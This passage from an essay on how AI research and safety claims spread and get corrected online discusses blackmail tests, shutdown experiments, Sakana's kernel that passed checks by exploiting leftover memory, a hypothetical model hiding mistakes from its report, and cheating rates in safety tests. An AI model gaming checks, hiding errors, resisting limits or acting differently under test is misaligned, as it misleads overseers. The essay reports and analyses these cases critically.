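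These incidents resemble the less dramatic reading of the o3 test, in which a model pursues its task past a limit that people thought they had set. They don't prove that the viral versions of the 2025 stories were right. No agent blackmailed anybody, and there is no sign that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to avoid being switched off. People who dismissed the shutdown experiments as a trick of wording, or who were waiting for a model that feared death, would have been badly prepared for July 2026.

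### Does ridicule punish the companies that disclose most?

Anthropic ran the blackmail test and published the result with the model. In response, some people trusted Anthropic less than companies that had published nothing comparable. VentureBeat quoted Casper Hansen, who works on language models, as calling some of the Anthropic safety team's statements "absolutely crazy" and saying they made him "root a bit more" for OpenAI. Fortune noted that Anthropic had released a full safety report with its new models, while some other leading companies had published theirs late or not at all.

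A company that looks hard for bad behaviour in its models will find some, and if it reports what it finds, people will make fun of it or take their business elsewhere. A company that doesn't look avoids this disclosure penalty because it has nothing embarrassing to report. If customers and journalists can't tell a safe model from an untested one, the easiest way to appear safe is to test less, or to describe the results so blandly that nobody quotes them. *Claude 4 You* includes the counterargument that a company publishing an ugly number looks terrible but also has the clearest incentive to bring it down.

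The 16-model study supports the first part of this argument. Anyone who switched to a rival because Claude blackmailed people in a test probably moved to a model that would do much the same. They were comparing a model that had a published result with models that didn't.

There is less evidence that the penalty changes what companies do. Anthropic kept publishing. It released the 16-model study within a month, the explanation of the blackmail a year later, and reports on real incidents during 2026. It also used the finding in Washington, where Clark cited the blackmail as an example of the risks the government should be able to test for. But if the mockery persuaded another company to drop a test or cut a paragraph from its system card, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

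The argument can also become an excuse for dismissing fair criticism. Customers had every right to object to a post saying that Claude would report them to the authorities, and it was reasonable to ask Anthropic under what conditions Claude would do so. Such criticism makes the next disclosure clearer, whereas jeering at a company for running the test at all gives its competitors a reason not to run their own.

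Critics can avoid rewarding companies that don't publish results by asking them for their results on the same test before making comparisons. Outside groups can also run the test themselves, as Palisade did with models from four companies. A company is penalized least for publishing its results when they appear in a chart with those of every other developer, because any company missing from the chart then has to explain why.

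## Public criticism and how errors are corrected

The viral stories about Claude and o3 distorted real results, but some widely shared results are themselves wrong. Critics on social media and forums often find the error within days, sometimes hours. Authors' responses vary much more, as does the chance that people who saw the original claim will hear about the correction.

Only the first of these five cases came from a safety organisation, but people argued about all of them much as they argue about safety findings.

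| Announcement | First serious objections | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety: a bot that forecasts at a superhuman level (8 September 2024) | Within four days | Defended the claim |
| Sakana AI: AI-written code that runs 10 to 100 times faster (20 February 2025) | Within about a day | Apologised within four days and published a stricter test in September |
| A rebuttal of Apple's paper on reasoning models (10 June 2025) | Within six days | Explained that it was a joke and softened a claim |
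| OpenAI staff: GPT-5 solved ten unsolved problems (October 2025) | Almost at once | Admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts |
| OpenAI: 722 manuscripts on mathematics problems (6 October 2026) | Within a day | Withdrew three and revised 14 |

### Leaked answers in a forecasting test

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, built a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Given a question such as whether China will invade Taiwan by 2030, the bot searched for news, listed arguments on each side and produced a probability. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the bot on 177 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The bot got 87.7% right and the crowd of human forecasters got 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

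The questions were about events that had already happened, so the test worked only if the bot could not look up the outcomes. The team believed that the training data for GPT-4o, the bot's underlying model, ended in October 2023, so they used events from after that date. They also limited the bot's searches to articles published before a certain date.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described trying such a search in the comments under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong version of the announcement. He searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", one of CAIS's own examples, with a cutoff of October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. CAIS's code checked the publication date stored in each web page, which for this article was also 2022, so the bot could apparently have read about events it was supposed to predict. Gwern Branwen,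 who writes about AI, added that even unedited old articles leak information. If Israel does attack Iran, articles that predicted the attack rise in the search results and those that ruled it out fall.

Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, ran CAIS's code on 324 newer questions. He compared Brier scores, which are the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and always answering 50%. Halawi also found that GPT-4o already had information about an event from late October 2023 that was in the Metaculus data, so its training data did not end when CAIS thought.

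The announcement thread got more than half a million views in two days, according to FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. FutureSearch pointed out that the bot had beaten the crowd only after CAIS adjusted the bot's raw answers, and that CAIS had not adjusted the crowd's. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and said so at the top of its critique. Within days, it removed a mistaken claim about which human forecasts CAIS had used and dated the edit.

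Habryka's example proved that answers could leak but not how many did. Halawi's test is more damaging evidence, although one commenter sensibly wanted someone else to repeat it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, kept defending the word "superhuman", and a team member replied that the team had screened out leaks more carefully than critics assumed. In June 2026, CAIS's page still called the bot superhuman and had no note about the dispute.

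AI forecasters have become much better since then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes ordinary models approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd by May 2026. But this progress doesn't justify the 2024 claim, because the test behind that claim could not support it.

### Speed-ups from a kernel that did nothing

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system for writing CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. It had already caught the system cheating by reusing earlier results and had thrown those results out (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*), but it had missed a similar trick.

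To pass the test, a new kernel had to produce the same output as the original code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, explains how a kernel could pass without calculating anything:

1. The test ran the original code, which left the correct answer in the chip's memory.
2. It then gave the new kernel the same part of the memory for its output, without clearing it first.
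3. The new kernel did nothing and finished almost instantly.
4. The test read the old answer from the memory, marked it correct and recorded an enormous speed-up.

Users on X ran the published kernels and noticed the problem within about a day. One found that a kernel listed as about 150 times faster than the original was three times slower.

Sakana admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", apologised to readers and promised to revise the paper. In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which describes a stricter test with varied inputs. A newer version of their system appeared to make the code 3.13 times faster on average across 200 of the old tasks, but only 1.49 times faster once they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes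 had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

This was the most useful correction of the five. Sakana explained how the error happened and gave a new figure that was much less impressive but still an improvement. The correction also gave safety researchers a clear example of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

### Apple's puzzles and a joke that people believed

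In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed when puzzles became complicated enough. Many people on X took this as proof that the models do not reason at all. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes one user who wrote that the models "just memorize patterns really well".

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) seemed to refute it. The paper listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as first author, and VentureBeat covered it as a serious reply. One of the paper's two main criticisms was right, but the other was badly exaggerated.

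The correct criticism concerned a puzzle in which pairs of characters cross a river in a boat under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple had included these versions and counted the models' answers as failures.

The other criticism concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, and a model that has to write out every move will run out of space. But the models were failing at around ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves. At roughly ten tokens (word fragments) a move, that is about 10,000 tokens, well below the 64,000 that Apple allowed. The token limit may therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not why the models began failing at around ten disks.

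Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, meant the paper as a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes him explaining that a researcher had told him conference submissions were often about this bad. He thought the satire was obvious, but many readers took the paper for ordinary research. The Decoder described it as full of errors. In the revised version, Lawsen (2025) changed the claim that the Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the models' limits to say that they "risk" exceeding them. He also removed Claude as an author because arXiv does not allow AI authors.

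People on both sides then misused the rebuttal. Some AI enthusiasts cited it as proof that Apple was wrong about everything. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. His description was fair, but readers who rejected the whole rebuttal because of the Hanoi mistake missed its valid objection that one of Apple's puzzles was impossible.

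### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started collecting them in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). His website marks a problem as open when he does not know of a solution.

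In October 2025, mathematician Mark Sellke accurately posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades. GPT-5 had found the solutions by searching existing literature, but Weil's small change in wording presented this as a mathematical breakthrough.

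In a short reply on X, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems*, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. He was as well placed as anyone to correct the claim, since he had written the list and knew what "open" meant on it. According to The Decoder, the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

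AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, so the case is a lesson about announcements, not about what AI can do now. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Bloom was one of nine mathematicians who signed a paper verifying that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Erdős posed in 1946. Finding ten forgotten solutions also helped Bloom by making his list more accurate. A post that described the result this way would have been true and still fairly impressive.

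### Three manuscripts out of 722

OpenAI withdrew the first of its 722 mathematics manuscripts less than a day after posting them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong plus or minus sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others failed because they depended on the same construction. OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in a public list of changes.

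金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载"停止与OpenAI合作"倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that each withdrawn manuscript came with an explanation of the fault. OpenAI also revised 14 others, for example to repair proofs or state assumptions more clearly. A spokesperson said the company would correct errors where it could and withdraw papers it could not repair.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, on the first day. That is not the error rate, because nobody could have studied more than a fraction of the manuscripts by then. The quick withdrawal was good practice. One mistake led to all three withdrawals, so anyone who relies on a result from a large batch should check what else in the batch it depends on.

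### What public criticism misses

Critics needed very little to find these faults. Habryka used a search engine, Sakana's critics had the company's code, and OpenAI had published its manuscripts online. Bloom only had to read the post about the Erdős problems.

Many safety results are harder to check because only the company has the model and the transcripts. If staff counted the wrong runs, outsiders can't tell from the thread.

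There does not appear to be a well-documented case from 2026 of a safety paper being corrected because of criticism on social media. Either safety papers have few serious errors or, more likely, people rarely check them closely enough to find the errors. The closest thing that year to a prominent safety finding being corrected after public scrutiny may be Anthropic's revised account of its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but questions from a member of Congress and work for an outside evaluator seem to have mattered more than arguments on X.

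Some papers also get much more attention than others. The CAIS thread attracted critics partly because hundreds of thousands of people saw it. A similar leak in a paper with 40 views could go uncorrected for years. *Can social media provide early warning of retraction?* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared tweets about 604 articles that were later retracted with tweets about 668 similar articles that were not. Before retraction, 8.3% of the retracted articles had received at least one critical tweet, compared with 1.5% of the others. A critical tweet is therefore a warning sign, but more than nine in ten of the retracted articles had none before retraction.

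A critical tweet is a weak sign that an article will be retracted, because retractions are rare. Suppose journals retract 1 in 500 articles. Out of 100,000 articles, they would retract 200, and about 17 of those would have a critical tweet. About 1,500 of the other 99,800 would also have one, so only around 1% of the articles with a critical tweet would be retracted. A reader therefore can't treat one hostile post as proof against an article. This doesn't mean that the critics are usually wrong, since many of the articles that aren't retracted may have serious flaws that journals never act on.

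Popularity does not guarantee a fast correction. A study published in May 2025 claimed that ChatGPT greatly benefited students' learning. People shared it widely and other papers cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over doubts about its reliability, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. A result that many people welcome may be widely read but draw little criticism.

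Criticism can also be wrong, and social media feeds do not favour careful critics over careless ones. Lawsen's joke paper spread because it had a clever title and its conclusion suited people who disliked Apple's conclusion. Claude wrote much of it, and models have improved a great deal since. Anyone can now use a model to produce a confident technical rebuttal to a paper, with equations, in a few minutes, while the authors may need a day to check whether it is right.

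### Whether corrections reach the same people

Most corrections arrive after the original claim has had its largest audience. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, tracked attention to 3,851 retracted papers and to similar papers that were not retracted. The retracted papers had received more attention in the news and on social media, and tweets about them were more critical. By the time of the retraction, people had largely stopped discussing the findings, and most new discussion was about the retraction. Someone who had read about a finding a year earlier could easily have missed the retraction.

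AI researchers often correct errors much faster than journals do, so their corrections have a better chance of reaching people who are still interested. But even a few days is slow for social media, given how early most clicks came in the Bitly study. By the time FutureSearch published its critique, the CAIS thread had probably reached most of the people it ever would.

News stories last longer than posts, and few outlets update them. The Decoder's headline, "AI system FiveThirtyNine reportedly outperforms human forecasters", qualifies the claim only with "reportedly". Halfacree handled the Sakana story better by putting an update with the company's admission above his original article, so readers now see the correction first.

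Corrections can also change as they spread. Bloom called Weil's claim a "misrepresentation", but The Decoder quoted him as saying "misinterpretation", which sounds more like an innocent mistake.

People who ask a chatbot about a paper may not hear of its retraction. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test by Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Newer models may do better, particularly if they look up each paper before answering. Authors can also help by putting the correction in the paper's title or abstract, where software will find it.

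### Community Notes

X has a correction system called Community Notes. Volunteers can write a note that adds context to a post, and other volunteers rate the note. X shows it to everyone only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This rule is meant to stop one political side from attaching notes to posts it dislikes.

When a note does appear, it reduces sharing. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received notes with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. Notes reduced later reposts by about 46% and later views by about 14%. Over the whole life of a post, they reduced reposts by only about 12% and views by about 6%.

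Timing explains most of the difference. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts, and 750 of them come before the note appears. If the note prevents 46% of the remaining 250, it stops 115 reposts, or 11.5% of the total. A note that appeared in the first hour could prevent far more.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) analysed about 1.7 million Community Notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90% of them never appeared publicly. Some were probably wrong or unnecessary, but others may have gone unpublished because too few people rated them.

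The system works better for some errors in AI announcements than for others. A note on Weil's post could have said that the ten problems already had published solutions and linked to them, and any careful reader could have confirmed this. But few volunteers could judge whether leaked search results had inflated a forecasting score. A safety finding may also divide people by whether they worry about AI, and a correct note could then fail to win support from both groups.

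Community Notes has an advantage over a normal correction because X can notify people who liked, replied to or reposted a post when it later receives a note. These notifications don't reach the much larger number of people who saw the post without interacting with it.

### How an author should respond

An author who receives a serious criticism should first reply that the team is checking it and give a date for an answer. This takes two minutes and shows readers of the thread that the claim is in doubt. Commenters on the CAIS post disagreed about how quickly researchers should respond. One objected to expecting researchers to change their minds within 24 hours and suggested one to two weeks for an initial response. That is reasonable for a full answer, but too long to leave half a million people with no sign that the claim might be wrong.

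Next, the author reproduces the fault by running the critic's example on the original code, then looks for other cases of the same problem, since the first one a critic finds is seldom the only one. If the criticism concerns the wording of a prompt, the author can try other wordings, as Palisade did after people objected to its o3 shutdown test. Sometimes a new test would settle the argument faster than a long defence. For example, a member of the Metaculus team invited CAIS to enter its bot in a contest on questions about the future, where no answers could leak, and offered to pay the model's running costs.

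If the critic is right, the author should say so plainly and thank them by name. If the critic is only partly right, the author should say which part. The acknowledgement should come before the explanation, because many readers will see only the first sentence.

Then the author should revise the preprint. arXiv keeps all earlier versions, so people can compare them, and lets authors add a comment next to the abstract. The comment should give the date, the error and its effect on the main result. The first page of Lawsen's revised rebuttal still shows the original date, 10 June 2025, so the change is easy to miss. OpenAI's list of changes and FutureSearch's dated edits are better examples. If the error invalidates the main result, the author should withdraw the paper, as OpenAI did. The old versions usually remain available, with a notice explaining the withdrawal.

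The author should also quote-post the original announcement with the correction. This puts both in the feeds of the author's followers, who are more likely than most to have seen the original. Posting the correction as a reply to the original helps people who find the announcement later.

Suppose the team behind the invented office experiment discovers a counting error. The model had left its mistake out of the report in 12 of 100 runs, but in 5 of those it had admitted the mistake to the supervisor in a separate message that the team's code did not read. The correct figure is 7. That may look like a small change. But the team had also reported a rate of 1 in 100 without the instruction to "finish the task whatever it takes". A difference between 12 and 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), while a difference between 7 and 1 could be (p = 0.06). The correction therefore has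 to cover both points:

> Correction: the model hid its mistake in 7 of 100 runs, not 12. In the other 5 it admitted the mistake in a separate message, which our code missed. We're now less sure that the "whatever it takes" instruction made the difference. New version: [link]

Finally, the author should contact the people who spread the claim, usually starting with the curating accounts and large accounts that shared the thread, newsletter writers, and any journalist who covered it. A reporter is more likely to act on an email that quotes the incorrect sentence from the article and supplies a corrected one. The author can also ask large accounts to repost the correction. Some won't, but a repost from the account that popularized the claim will usually reach more of the people who saw it than repeated posts by the author.

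If the criticism is wrong, the author should still answer it once, with evidence, and link to that answer when people repeat the point. Arguing with every critic takes time and shows the bad argument to more people. A short list of common objections on the paper's web page works better.

### Deleting a post or adding to it

Deleting a false post stops people from reposting it. If the correction is only in a reply, the original can still spread, and most people who see a repost will never open the replies.

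But deletion also has drawbacks. People who saw the claim aren't told it was wrong, and replies and quote-posts that explained the mistake no longer show what they were responding to. Screenshots and news articles survive too. eWeek and Fortune, for example, quoted Weil's deleted post about the Erdős problems. Critics may also see a silent deletion as an attempt to hide the error. Bowman explained why he had removed his post about Claude contacting the authorities, which was better than saying nothing, but people kept sharing copies.

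Whether to delete a flawed post should depend on what is wrong with it. If the main claim is true but lacks a condition, the author can leave the post up and add the condition in a quote-post. If the main claim is false and people are still sharing it, the author should delete the post and immediately post a screenshot of the original with "WRONG" written across it, along with the correction and a link.

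Deleting a thread is also less damaging when people can still check what the author claimed, for example on a paper's web page that gives the original wording, the date of the deletion and the reason for it. But a thread that has stopped spreading is usually worth keeping with its correction attached, because newspapers, other papers and old posts may link to it for years.

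## Checking a safety claim found in a feed

Corrections often miss the people who saw the original claim, so anyone who wants to repost a finding or rely on it should check it first. For most claims, this takes about ten minutes:

1. Find the original source, meaning the paper, system card or data page, not an article about it (two minutes).
2. Find the sentence or figure there that matches the post (two minutes).
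3. Read off the denominator, which is the number of runs, tasks or people behind a percentage (one minute).
4. Look for the comparison condition, such as the same test without a suspicious instruction (one minute).
5. See whether the researchers built the test to provoke the behaviour (one minute).
6. Check the model version and the date (one minute).
7. Search for replies by people who ran the test or the analysis themselves (two minutes).

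The quickest way to do the second step is usually to search the document for the number in the post. A reader who can't find the source should not repost the claim. Most of these steps only show whether the post matches the research. The last one can also help show whether the research is right, if someone else has checked it.

### Working through METR's time-horizon chart

METR's time-horizon chart, one of the most widely shared figures in AI, plots models by release date and by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), techno-optimists cite it as evidence that machines will soon match skilled humans, and people worried about AI safety as evidence of approaching disaster. Huckins (2026) examined such readings for MIT Technology Review in *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. Sydney Von Arx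 of METR told Huckins, in a remark quoted by Thompson, that people were overinterpreting the chart in several ways.

In November 2026, a reader might have seen the headline "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work" (Faisal, 2026). The full headline continues "but It Still Fails the Judgment Test", which a hurried reposter could easily drop. The original source is a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal took the "work week" from The Information, whose coverage of the report named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that had reached that level.

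The matching figure is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

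P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- **P** is the model's predicted chance of completing a task.
- **t** is the time the task takes a human.
- **h** is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half.
- **β** sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The headline leaves out the 50% success rate, which matters a great deal because the horizon is not a sharp limit. According to *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of LessWrong posts (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.81. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

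The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

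The number of tasks also matters. In March 2026, the chart was based on about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) considered the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. METR added longer tasks for the November report, but Faisal notes that the times humans take to complete them are mostly estimates.

Faisal's article gives no confidence interval for the "work week", but earlier results suggest it could be very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test suite had few very long tasks and the model had nearly reached the suite's limit.

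A reader should check which humans the comparison uses. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR built the test to measure ability, not to provoke bad behaviour, so the question is whether the tasks suit the models. Most have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and companies train models extensively on problems of that kind. The November report added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).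 Still, the best recent models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The date matters because METR revises the chart. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, as tdko noted on LessWrong. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A screenshot of the chart from any of those months may omit a correction or warning that now applies.

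### What people found when they redid the analysis

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" to estimate how long tasks take humans. The objection has some merit because most of the contractors METR timed attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The important question is whether it undermines the trend or only the individual estimates.

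ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human task times affects METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28–47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have used stronger people on harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time.

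Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on the chart's usual scale. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

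These three reanalyses used METR's own data, so they would share any fault in the tasks themselves. They are still good evidence on the statistics, and they support confidence in rapid growth more than in any single model's horizon. An accurate version of the claim might be:

> METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra can do about half of the software and AI research tasks that take a skilled person a working week. The human completion times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates, and AI still does worse on work that needs judgement.

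### Three common misreadings of the chart

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, using human time as the unit. Many people take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. *The Autonomous Frontier*, a chapter of an online book from Zero Shot Press, presents METR's question as "How long can the model keep working on its own?" METR rejects this reading on its page with a plain "No". AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Working for longer doesn't necessarily mean a longer horizon either, since METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

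A task shorter than the horizon isn't necessarily safe to hand over to an AI. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the chart's main authors explained that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending the GPT-5 curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 30 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. By the same note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

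People also apply the figure to all kinds of work. The Star reports that chief executives have changed strategy because they think AI might eventually replace whole departments. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs involve other people and less clearly defined goals. When METR applied its method to tasks where a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would be about 7 to 18 minutes on such tasks.

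Even within AI companies, ordinary work looks harder than the chart's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam compared these with horizons others had extrapolated from METR's chart, which were 33 and 41 times longer. The gap is a good reason not to use the chart to predict how much of a job AI can do. Naam's title goes too far, though, because the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

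### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public page of results from its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A post might turn this into "Google's AI cheats on most tasks".

Checking the model version is enough to reject that post, because another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The denominator is runs of Gray Swan's scenarios, not tasks that customers give the models. Researchers have to make cheating possible to measure it, so a reader should check how tempting each scenario made it and whether the instructions prohibited it.

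Having only 25 scenarios limits the smaller comparisons. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1% could come almost entirely from a single scenario. More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't solve this, because repeating a scenario doesn't show how a model would behave in a different one.

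The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large for one odd scenario to explain, and is good evidence that the two models behave very differently in these tests. A company choosing between them could reasonably start by running both on its own tasks. The gap does not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 0.8% of real jobs, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as OpenAI acknowledged about its anti-scheming results. The other models on the tracker provide a useful comparison, but the next step is for someone outside Gray Swan to run the same or similar scenarios.

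### Automated and sensational summaries

Some accounts and websites use AI to summarise far more papers and articles than their owners could read. Others write their own summaries but open them with "BREAKING" or announce that researchers have "just proved" something. Both can alert readers to work they would otherwise miss, but checking a claim requires looking beyond these summaries.

Summaries of Huckins' article about misreadings of METR's chart soon introduced new errors. One website's AI summary described METR, an independent non-profit, as an MIT research group, apparently because the article had appeared in MIT Technology Review. AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* described the chart as a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve, getting both the format and the subject wrong. AInauten News disclosed that it had used a single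 source and linked to it, so a reader could quickly find the mistake.

Newsroom America's article on the November update lists two sources, but both summarize the same MIT Technology Review article. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months. METR's January note gives six to seven months for the long-run trend in the original paper, while four months is closer to estimates for recent models. Over two years, task lengths would grow 64-fold if they doubled every four months, but about 11-fold if they doubled every seven. Faisal gives the same four-month figure, but he also drew on MIT Technology Review, so his article doesn't independently confirm Newsroom America's.

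A summary is more trustworthy if it names the paper's authors, links directly to the paper and includes at least one condition or limitation. An account that links only to its own newsletter warrants more caution.

No fact-checking site seems to specialise in technical claims about AI, so readers have to look in several places. LessWrong is useful for reanalyses of safety results, and Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own tests of models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. This is a more direct test of whether AI can do an employee's work than METR's chart, although it covers only one organisation.

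### Views, followers and badges

A high view count can make an error more likely to attract critics, but it doesn't mean anybody has checked the claim. Follower counts are no better evidence of accuracy, because people also follow accounts for jokes, news and arguments, and some followers may be automated. Follows from several researchers who work on the same problem are more informative, though they may follow the author because they disagree.

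X has sold its blue badge to subscribers since late 2022, so the badge does not show that anyone has checked the holder's qualifications. Some organisations' accounts have other badges, which can help readers avoid impostors. Confirming who runs an account is worthwhile when the claim depends on who is making it, for example when somebody says they ran the experiment. The surest way is to find a link to the account on the person's own website or their employer's.

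Even an authentic post by a famous person may contain nothing to check. In August 2026, Elon Musk posted a bar chart on X with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* (Novak, 2026) notes that the chart had dates along the bottom but no vertical axis, so the rising bars could have stood for spending, data centres or test scores. When Novak asked Grok to explain the chart, it interpreted a joke in one of the labels but referred to "whatever the metric represents". ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data came with code and a list of what it could not test, but it had no comments soon after it appeared.

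## What a following does for a safety researcher's career

A large following might help a researcher get a job, though it is poor evidence that the researcher's claims are right. The best evidence comes from economics, where a randomised experiment found that job candidates whose papers were shared by established economists got slightly more campus visits. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in AI safety, so most of the evidence in that field comes from people's accounts of their own careers.

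### An experiment on economists looking for jobs

Economists finishing a PhD mostly look for jobs in the same few months each year. They apply in the autumn with one main paper, have first interviews around the new year, and hope for campus visits, the last stage before an offer.

*Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 519 candidates in the 2022–23 season. Each candidate wrote a post about their paper, and the researchers published all the posts from one Twitter account with about 2,000 followers. They asked 80 established economists to quote-post 247 of the posts, usually about three each. The other 272 candidates got only the original post.

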